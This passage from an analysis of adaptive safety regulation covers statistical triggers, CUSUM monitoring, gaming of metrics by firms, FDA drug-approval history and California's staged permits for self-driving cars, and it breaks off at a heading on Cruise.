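If the number of users doubles and the product's safety doesn't change, reports double to 8 a month and the trigger fires as quickly as if the product had become twice as dangerous. A rule based on raw counts therefore penalises products for gaining users. It can also miss a real increase in danger. If the product becomes twice as dangerous while use halves, reports stay at 4 a month.

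The authority therefore has to measure exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that incidents involving self-driving cars in California stayed about level between late 2020 and late 2024. Incidents per million miles fell slightly over the same period, but the decline was small enough to be chance.

Dividing injuries by exposure doesn't give a reliable trigger when exposure is low. The city with the delivery robots planned to cut its fleet at two injuries per 100,000 deliveries over three months. If the robots make only 50,000 deliveries in that time, one injury is enough. With a true rate of one injury per 100,000 deliveries, half the threshold, that would happen in 39% of quarters. With a million deliveries at the same true rate, the city would expect 10 injuries and cut the fleet at 20. Chance alone would produce at least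 20 in about 0.3% of quarters.

A better test is how unlikely the count is, given the amount of use. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends this for medicines. It suggests calculating the probability of seeing so many cases by chance, then repeating the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, in case most went unreported. Heavy use makes this kind of trigger more accurate. If reports normally average 8 a month, a trigger at 15 gives a false alarm every 58 months and detects a doubling in 1.6 months. Both figures are better than those for a trigger at 9 when reports average 4 a month. An authority that keeps use small to limit harm therefore gets a weaker signal.

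Exposure data can't correct for changes in people's willingness to report. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted about 6 reports of adverse reactions a month before any press coverage, and 79 a month while television news was running stories about patients who blamed the new tablets. That increase would have set off any trigger in the table above, even though the medicine was the same in both periods. Some of those patients may have felt worse because they expected to.

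A change in the law can also raise the number of reports. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports about ADHD medicines between 2017 and 2018 to European rules that made companies pass on non-serious cases. An authority that makes AI companies report incidents for the first time should expect its counts to jump, and will need a new baseline before it can use them in a trigger.

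### Adding up small deviations

A monthly trigger has no memory. Three months with 7, 8 and 8 reports would never set off a trigger at 9, although together they are nearly twice the normal number. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

Here Xₜ is the number of reports in month t, and k is a reference value between the normal average and the average the authority wants to detect. Quiet months lower the total, but never below zero, so a long good record doesn't offset a later deterioration. For a rise from 4 to 8, the standard formula that Heidema and colleagues give, (8 − 4)/ln(8/4), puts k at 5.8. With k rounded to 6, the three months above bring the total to 1, then 3, then 5.

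If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 5, false alarms come about every 14 years. The chart takes an average of 3.1 months to detect a doubling and 9.3 months to detect a 50% rise. A plain trigger at 10 gives more frequent false alarms and detects both changes more slowly. The improvement is modest but useful, and it is largest for small changes that persist. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) found a similar benefit on a much shorter timescale, in detecting when an AI model's text turns to fabrication. Adding up a score detected this 4.5 tokens sooner than applying a threshold to the same score, at equal rates of false alarms.

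Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested CUSUM charts on past records from a maternity unit in Bristol, tracking how often babies were in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers, the chart would have raised alarms at the 755th and 1,387th births of 2005, when staff could still have looked for a cause. As with any trigger, reducing false alarms would have slowed detection. Raising the alarm limit from 1 to 1.5 would have increased the average gap between false alarms from 1,730 births to 4,420, but it would also have increased the average delay in detecting a 50% rise in the odds of a poor outcome from 710 births to 1,300. They chose the lower limit because poor outcomes were rare and a higher limit could easily have let the unit's earlier, worse rate return unnoticed.

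### Slowing down and starting again

A rule with a single threshold for both slowing and resuming is erratic. If the average has risen to 8 reports a month and use stays the same, a month with 9 or more is nearly as likely as a month with fewer, and the authority would reverse its decision about six times a year, too often for firms to plan around. If it instead slowed at 9 but resumed only after a month with 4 or fewer, it would reverse its decision about twice a year while the average stayed at 8, and would resume about 1.6 months after the average returned to 4. Engineers do the same with alarms. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes an electricity grid alarm that starts when a cumulative sum crosses a threshold and ends only when the sum has fallen back to around zero.

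Slowing down also reduces the evidence available for deciding when to resume. When the city halves its fleet, deliveries fall from 50,000 a quarter to 25,000. Its condition for resuming was three months below one injury per 100,000 deliveries, which at that volume means a quarter without an injury. Even at the dangerous rate of two per 100,000, 61% of quarters would meet that condition. By the rule of three, the city would need 300,000 deliveries without an injury to be 95% sure that the rate was below one per 100,000, which would take three years. A complete suspension produces no delivery data, so the city would need a different condition for resuming, such as a repair that inspectors have tested.

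### When firms know the trigger

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. More generally, under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. A company whose growth depends on injury reports can make its product safer, but it can also put the complaint form behind five menus. If half the people who would have reported an injury give up, the company will still receive 4 reports a month after its injury rate doubles. The company can also inflate its exposure. For example, a self-driving fleet that adds thousands of easy motorway miles will lower its crash rate without any improvement in the software.

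Using several signals helps, since a company that discourages complaints can't as easily alter hospital records or insurance claims. But more signals mean more false alarms. If five independent signals each gave a false alarm once every 47 months on average, the authority would get one about every 10 months. It could wait until two signals fired in the same month, which would happen by chance only about once in 19 years. But it might be slow to catch a harm that shows up in only one signal.

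Auditors can check whether a company reports its numbers honestly. If they pick 300 closed complaints at random and find no concealed injury, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most about 1% of the complaints conceal one. This won't reveal injuries that nobody complained about, so auditors also need records that the company doesn't control. Tests that the authority keeps secret are harder to prepare for than published ones, but each use risks leaking the questions, and a company can still train its system on the kind of task it expects. These checks don't remove the incentive to cheat, which grows with the amount of money that depends on the trigger.

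### Near misses and minor failures

Severe harms are rare, so an authority would like to count more common events that precede them. American roads had about 70 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes for every death in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that they cause no more injuries than human drivers. For crashes, the distance is 1.6 million miles, which their fleet of 100 cars would cover in a month. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer minor accidents than human drivers in some locations, in data covering just over 7 million miles. At the human rate, 0.08 deaths would be expected over that distance, too few for a count of deaths to show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous.

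Minor failures predict severe ones when both have the same cause and luck decides how bad the result is. A delivery robot that fails to see a pedestrian may miss her by a few centimetres or knock her into the road. If an update halves such failures, it should roughly halve the serious injuries too. But different failures lead to serious harm at different rates. *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems*, a plan for judging software that helps doctors prescribe, states, "Errors are important only insofar as they portend adverse events". It therefore proposes to estimate the path from error to injury separately for wrong doses, missed allergies and other kinds of mistake.

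Minor incidents are a poor guide to deaths when the two have different causes. Counting scraped bumpers in car parks does little to predict whether a car will recognise a lorry lying across a motorway at night. The ratio can also change with the technology. A cautious self-driving car might be hit from behind more often and still kill fewer people, so the human drivers' ratio of 70 injuries per death may not apply to it. Regulators can measure the new ratio only after enough deaths have occurred, and precursors were supposed to remove the need to wait for them.

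Near misses and harmless errors are least useful for predicting deliberate misuse. Someone using an AI model to break into a hospital's network will try not to leave near misses for anyone to count, and thousands of harmless wrong answers to other users don't help predict whether he will succeed. Direct tests of what the model can do are more informative. But if no such attack has ever happened, nobody has data on how well a test score predicts one, and an authority that bases a trigger on the score is relying on an argument about how the harm would occur.

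## Drug approval: what slower and faster review did

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most useful record of any drug regulator, because Congress slowed its reviews in 1962 and sped them up in 1992. Economists still disagree about how each change affected patients.

### How approval limits exposure

A company that has tested a new compound in animals needs the FDA's permission to give it to people. In phase 1 a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy, take it so that the company can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tries it on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger randomised trials. The company then submits everything to the FDA, whose reviewers recheck the data and negotiate the label, the official text that tells doctors what the drug is for and what its dangers are. (Medical devices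 that use AI go through a separate process.)

The number of people exposed to a new drug grows in steps during trials and then jumps after approval, when any number of doctors can prescribe it. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article on trials for lung disease, puts the mean enrolment of a phase 3 trial at about 630. Two such trials, with half the patients on the new drug, would test it on about 630 people. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffers could still affect up to one patient in 210. Many companies test their drugs on more people than that, but a popular drug may have millions of users. Longer review does little to reveal side effects too rare to occur in the trials, because reviewers can find only what the trial data contain.

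### The drug lag

Until 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

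The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious estimate of the new law's costs in 1973. By his count, companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound not sold before) each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to the amendments. He then used what people paid for the new drugs that did appear to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, gives his result as a net cost of $300–400 million a year. He also concluded that the law had not reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He argued that ineffective drugs should lose sales over time as doctors learn they don't work and stop prescribing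 them, but sales of drugs from before 1962 had not fallen noticeably more with age than sales of later drugs.

That second conclusion looks weak. The amendments also required a review of drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 such products ineffective. Doctors had evidently gone on prescribing many of them. Other changes complicate the cost estimate. After thalidomide, companies would probably have tested more carefully whatever Congress did, and the number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain, though less steeply. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) challenged Peltzman's analysis in the journal that had published it. His defenders can fairly reply that thalidomide doesn't justify the new efficacy test, because Kelsey had held the drug back under the old law.

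William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing Britain and the United States over the same years. He found that between 1962 and 1971, drugs available only in Britain outnumbered those available only in the United States by nearly four to one. He called the difference the "drug lag". Critics of the FDA still use this kind of comparison. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) lists it as one of three bodies of evidence that the agency does more harm than good.

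A country loses out by not having a drug only if the drug is good. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type did prove to save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right about the treatment, but practolol turned out to be a bad example. Because of the delay, American patients went without a valuable kind of medicine for years but also avoided one dangerous version of it.

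### Buying speed in 1992

By the late 1980s patients, especially people with AIDS, were complaining about delay too. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between patients, the industry and the FDA. Companies would pay a fee with each application, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency would decide on most applications within six months for "priority" drugs, those that promised a real improvement on existing treatment, and within 12 months (later 10) for the rest. The average review time fell from 31 months for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 to under 17 months for those approved between 1996 and 2001.

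The law is far from a perfect natural experiment because it applied to all new drugs at once, leaving no untreated group for comparison, and because it changed both the number of reviewers and who paid for them. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tried to separate these effects using data on 843 applications from 1977 to 2000. Review became 3.3 months faster for every 100 extra staff, and it mattered little whether taxpayers or companies paid for them. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, told Outsourcing-Pharma (*PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"*, 2003) that the benefit of extra staff was visible several years before the act. That rate can't hold indefinitely. The FDA's drug centre gained about 1,350 employees between 1981 and 2005, which at 3.3 months per hundred would have cut reviews by 45 months, more than their original length. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt,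 Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005), however, credits the user-fee laws with a substantial reduction beyond the existing trend.

Extra staff can do the same checks sooner, but a deadline can also lead the same staff to do fewer checks. Whether faster review harmed patients therefore depends partly on what made it faster.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the act's gains and losses in life-years. From sales figures, they estimated that earlier access was worth $7–20 billion to consumers and $7–11 billion to producers, and converted the total into 140,000–310,000 life-years saved. To estimate the losses, they counted every drug that was submitted in the first two five-year rounds of the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They attributed all these withdrawals to the act and assumed the drugs had never helped anybody, which gave a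 loss of at most 56,000 life-years.

The gap between the benefits and harms of faster review is smaller than these figures suggest. Dividing the dollars by the life-years gives $100,000 at both ends of the range, so the life-years are just the dollar gains converted at that rate, and they include company profit. The consumers' share is 70,000–200,000 life-years, worth at least $7 billion at the same rate. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the maximum safety cost at $5.6–16.6 billion, the top of which is well above that $7 billion. The estimate that Philipson and colleagues call an "extreme upper bound" also leaves out anyone harmed by a drug that stayed on sale. Faster review probably still did more good than harm, but how much more depends on the harm to those uncounted patients.

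Withdrawals are a poor way to tell whether the act let more dangerous drugs through. Berndt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the shares of drugs withdrawn before and after the act. Suppose companies launched 300 drugs in each period, and the act raised the share dangerous enough to withdraw from 3% to 4.5%. The expected number of withdrawals would rise from 9 to 13.5, and a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in six.

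Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Within two years of approval, they had drawn 96,751 reports of serious adverse reactions, including 17,797 deaths. She adjusted for how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was, how ill its users were and other factors. AHRQ, a government agency that helped pay for the study, reports in its summary, *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, that a review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths. For an average drug, that would be about 37 more serious reports and six more reported deaths. The fees themselves made little difference once she had accounted for review speed.

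Reports don't prove that the drug caused the harm, and the FDA speeds up review most for drugs that treat the sickest people, who have more bad outcomes on any treatment. Olson's adjustments may not fully account for that difference. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used similar data and found no significant effect of review time. In their analysis, novel drugs had more serious events, as did drugs that reached the United States before or soon after their first launch abroad.

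Their result for foreign launches suggests an uncomfortable reading of the drug lag, in which learning by waiting depends on learning by doing in other countries. A country that approves a drug two years after its neighbours learns from their patients, but the first country to approve it can't.

### Decisions made against the clock

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that were all approved under the same law, rather than drugs approved before and after it. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, compared with 3% of the other drugs.

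The FDA replied at once that it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July, Carpenter published corrected figures of 15% and 5%. He conceded that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected comparison covers 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 226 others, so the finding rests on roughly 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, a few errors in the records matter a good deal. Carpenter's team and Throckmorton also can't have been counting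 deadlines in the same way if only 88 of the 314 drugs were near one.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how deadlines affect officials. A missed deadline is visible at once and could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, whereas a poor decision may come to light only years later, or never. Officials should therefore rush to finish as the deadline approaches and relax once it has passed, and approvals follow this pattern closely. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before 1992. Among 337 drugs from the deadline years, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of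 a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

The suspected mechanism is that a deadline cuts short the work done towards the end of a review, when officials and the company settle the wording of warnings and the plans for managing known risks. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could still be worth having if the time saved outweighs the harm.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Andreas Schick, Michael Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli reject even the basic link. They report that it is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct errors in the data and add plausible confounding variables.

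Nicholas Downing and colleagues found some support for Carpenter in 2017. They followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, and those approved near a deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety events. But drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days, presumably the easy cases, had less than half the rate of the others. This fits the idea that hurrying to finish a review is dangerous, and counts against the idea that a short review is dangerous in itself. The evidence isn't fully independent of Carpenter's, since many of the same drugs are in both datasets.

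### Approve first, confirm later

In 1992 the FDA also began granting accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale because it improves a surrogate measure, something quicker to observe than the benefit patients want. A cancer drug, for example, may shrink tumours long before anyone can tell whether it helps patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a real benefit, the drug gets regular approval, and if it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval. In outline this is an adaptive rule, with a signal, an authority and an instrument, and it is now routine. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, more than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have been approved based on a surrogate measure.

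After accelerated approval, the signal of whether a drug works often comes late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found 104 applications with unfinished trials. Of these, 35 had passed a planned completion date, four of them by between five and 12 years. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* gives the total number of applications since 1992 as 278. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the total, half of them since January 2021, which would leave roughly half confirmed. About one in five of the resolved cases therefore ended in withdrawal. A scheme for taking chances on promising drugs should produce some failures, but the trouble is how long patients take the drugs that fail, and at what price. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance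 programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs whose trials were overdue.

The delays probably arise because, once a drug is on sale, a confirmatory trial costs its maker money and can end its sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial and risk getting the placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug. Trials can be quick when the incentives favor finishing them. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* follows 52 postmarketing requirements for drugs that the FDA had singled out as especially promising. By January 2024 companies had met 26 of them, in a median of 27.6 months. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* reports that trials of HIV drugs were notably fast. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examines 102 cancer uses that eventually won regular approval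 and finds that the most beneficial drugs tended to win it soonest. A late trial is therefore a warning about the drug that a regulator can see before any results arrive.

Withdrawing a drug after a bad result has also been slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, the agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 while the company contested the proposal.

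Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a shorter procedure. The first change is probably the most important, because it applies while the company still needs the agency's approval. In January 2025 the inspector general nevertheless described the confirmatory trial, the FDA's main safeguard, as "limited in execution". Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that the FDA accepted a recommendation to document its meetings with companies better, but not one for clearer guidelines on when to consult its internal council on accelerated approval.

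### Harms that surface after approval

Ordinary approvals carry no such condition, and their problems also take years to emerge. By February 2017, 32% of Downing's 222 drugs had a new safety problem serious enough for official action. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* lists three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years.

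It took four years to settle whether an early sign of heart risk from the painkiller Vioxx was real. Merck began selling the drug in 1999, after a six-month priority review. In 2000 a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart, which the trial couldn't disprove because it had no placebo group. The FDA added the findings to the label in 2002. A placebo-controlled trial settled the question in 2004. It was meant to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, and it found 1.50 cardiovascular events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug worldwide. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000–140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

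Doctors' reports of side effects were very unlikely to reveal that a painkiller was causing heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor who sees one more has no reason to blame the drug. The agency had also put little of its new money into monitoring side effects. The National Academies noted that user fees supplied 42.5% of the drug centre's $518 million budget in 2006 and that the growth in funding had gone largely into shortening reviews.

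In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build a monitoring system, which became Sentinel. In Sentinel, insurers and hospital groups keep their own records, which cover well over 100 million people in all. To study a question, the FDA sends them a program to run on those records, and they return totals instead of patients' files. Unlike voluntary reports, the records also show how many people took a drug.

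An early test concerned dabigatran, an anticoagulant approved in 2010. Doctors reported far more bleeding with it than with warfarin, the older drug it was replacing, because they were watching an unfamiliar drug closely. In the insurance records, new users of dabigatran had 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for new users of warfarin. But those rates took little account of differences between the two groups of patients. When Graham and colleagues (2015) compared closely matched Medicare patients, dabigatran caused 28% more major bleeding in the gut than warfarin and about two-thirds less in the brain. Measuring bleeds against days of use had prevented a false alarm, but finding the higher risk of gut bleeding required better matching of patients.

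It is unclear whether the 2007 powers have made the agency quicker overall. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the law. According to AJMC's summary, *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, which covers 560 drugs, some kinds of action came earlier, but the time to the first action of any kind did not change significantly. Sentinel provides officials with signals, but they weigh each case, and no rate in the system obliges the FDA to act.

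### How much proof for which disease

An authority could also change the standard of proof instead of how fast its staff work. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat ask why that figure should be the same for every disease. Rejecting a drug that works leads to more deaths when the disease is deadly and has no other treatment, while the side effects of a useless drug may be much the same whatever the disease.

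A simplified version shows the calculation. Say a trial produces a score z that varies around 0 for a useless drug and around 3.24 for one that works, with a standard deviation of 1. A drug that works will then pass the usual test 90% of the time. Let L₁ be the loss from approving a useless drug and L₂ the loss from rejecting a good one, and let the two kinds of drug be equally likely beforehand. Expected losses are smallest if the authority approves when

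z > 1.62 + ln(L₁/L₂)/3.24

| Which mistake is worse | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a useless drug, by 10 times | 1% | 18% |
| Approving a useless drug, by 3 times | 2.5% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Rejecting a good drug, by 10 times | 18% | 1% |

The usual 2.5% threshold is therefore right, in this example, only if approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting a good one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat estimate the losses from data on deaths and disability, and choose the best trial size along with the threshold. For pancreatic cancer they recommend a threshold of 23.9–27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of those who have it, they recommend 1.2–1.5%, so by their estimate the FDA is too lenient there.

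The calculation's weak point is its assumption about how many candidates work. If the high threshold led companies to submit more long shots, so that only one candidate in ten worked, the 18% in the last row should fall to about 6%. Adopting the threshold would then change the odds used to set it. But officials who use the calculation have to state how they weigh the two errors, which they can avoid doing with a uniform 2.5%.

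### Faster lanes since 2025

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that a very short review can work. Pfizer and BioNTech applied to the FDA on 20 November 2020 and received emergency authorisation on 11 December. *Peltzman Revisited* judges the net benefits of that year's accelerated vaccine approval to be unprecedented. The FDA had substantial evidence from a trial of more than 43,000 people. Infection was so common that 170 cases occurred within months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Even so, a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, was detected only in 2021, after millions of doses.

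In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promise companies a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The vouchers go to products that serve "national priorities", which include manufacturing drugs in the United States. The first approval, in December 2025, went to an American-made version of Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that the agency had first approved in 2002. A two-month review of a known drug is weak evidence of how well such a fast review would work for a new one. If safety problems take about as long to emerge as they did for the drugs in Downing's study, the safety record of new voucher drugs won't be clear soon. The FDA also needs enough reviewers to meet the shorter deadlines. In March 2025 the health department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 employees, though it said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers. If added staff made reviews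 faster in the 1990s, shortening the deadline without adding staff is riskier than the 1992 bargain, which did both.

The agency's leaders said in February 2026 that one main trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, it would pass two trials once in 1,600 attempts and a single trial once in 40, before counting the supporting evidence. Requiring only one trial also means that fewer good drugs fail. If a good drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial, 10% of such drugs would fail a single trial, while 19% would fail at least one of two. *From Signal to Certainty* puts the median cost of such a trial at about $19 million and accepts that a flexible standard may be better than a rigid one, provided companies complete robust studies after approval. The history of accelerated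 approval gives little reason to expect that they will. Some reformers want to stop requiring proof of efficacy before approval, which would need an act of Congress, as RAPS's *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness* explains.

### Doctors, courts and insurers

The FDA decides when a drug may go on sale, but not how quickly people start using it. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for any disease, including those the agency never reviewed it for, and advertising can make a new drug widely used before its risks are known. Merck spent about $160 million advertising Vioxx to American consumers in 2000, the year a trial first suggested that the drug could cause heart attacks.

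In 2007, three years after it stopped selling Vioxx, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over the drug. The settlement may have made other companies more careful, but it came too late to slow the use of Vioxx. Philipson and Sun question whether lawsuits add much safety where the FDA already dictates the precautions, since companies may pass the cost on in higher prices. Their estimate of the possible gain to consumers from limiting such liability is too wide to be useful, ranging from $47.8 billion to $754.7 billion a year.

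Insurers can act sooner, although they usually pay full price for a drug before its benefit is confirmed. Medicare made an exception for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA had granted it accelerated approval in June 2021, against the advice of its expert committee, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. *A review of public comments* found that most people who commented on Medicare's plans thought evidence of benefit to patients was lacking. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for the drug only for patients in approved clinical trials, which tied its use to collecting the missing evidence. Few patients took it, and its maker, Biogen, abandoned the drug and its confirmatory trial in 2024.

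## Self-driving car permits: staged rollout under observation

Officials who license self-driving cars can confine a company to certain streets, hours and speeds, watch how its cars behave, and relax the limits later. This lets them keep more control than a drug regulator, who has little say over how many people take a medicine once it is on sale.

### California's ladder

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues self-driving car permits for three stages. A company first tests its cars on public roads with a trained driver who can take over at any moment. It then tests them with nobody at the wheel, and finally deploys them, meaning it offers them to the public. The rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and the DMV could issue permits for the later stages from April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules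 for Autonomous Vehicles*.

A permit to test with a driver covers the whole state, but a driverless permit covers only the area and conditions the company has specified. WeRide, for example, may test driverless cars in San Jose and Santa Clara during the day, at up to 50 miles per hour. Few companies reach the later stages. In lists from October and November, California DMV (2026) names 26 companies that may test with a driver, six that may test without one and four that may deploy.

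A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, the CPUC requires the company to hold a DMV permit first. Companies with a CPUC pilot permit give free rides, and those with a deployment permit can charge.

The DMV can restrict or suspend its own permits, which also stops passenger service because the CPUC's permits depend on them. The CPUC can stop a company from carrying passengers but not from driving empty cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, can investigate defects and force a recall, which for these cars usually means a software update. Cities do not issue permits, but the state's revised rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,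 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let local emergency officials close an area to self-driving cars. Companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

The same rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each testing stage. They also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. In the cities where Waymo, the largest American operator, runs its cars, human drivers are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car as dangerous as those drivers would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car three times as dangerous would have a 57% chance. Officials therefore have to rely on the safety case and on what they see after they issue the permit.

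### States that let companies set the pace

Arizona has never required approval at each stage. In 2015, Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies to support testing, and a 2018 order mainly required companies with driverless cars to certify that the cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if something failed. Texas passed a law in 2017 that barred cities from regulating self-driving cars and required little more than insurance, a data recorder and compliance with traffic law. A 2025 Texas law requires commercial driverless operators to get an authorisation, which the state can suspend.

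Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has worked under all three systems.

| | Phoenix | San Francisco | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides open to anyone | October 2020 | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| Driverless miles by June 2024 | 15.4 million | 5.9 million | 14,000 |
| Driverless miles by June 2026 | 92.1 million | 82.4 million | 21.1 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
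| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.95 | 6.71 | 3.25 |

The permits probably explain part of San Francisco's later start, but the city is also much harder to drive in, with more than three times Phoenix's rate of injury crashes among human drivers. San Francisco has since nearly caught up. The Verge Today reported about 300 Waymo cars in each city in 2024, and Los Angeles's 67 million miles now put California well ahead of Arizona.

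Waymo's own injury rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are close enough that the difference could be chance. Permits may still help, since the company can use what it learns under Californian scrutiny to improve its cars in Arizona too. Uber's case is a harder test of Arizona's approach. In December 2016 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars that Uber was testing in San Francisco without a permit, and the company moved its tests to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Arizona had the power to stop Uber, but it didn't require officials to examine the cars before then.

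Tesla's case shows how much the Texas and California systems can still differ. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started removing the employee from some cars. As of October 2026, California still allowed it only to test with a driver.

### The rise and suspension of Cruise

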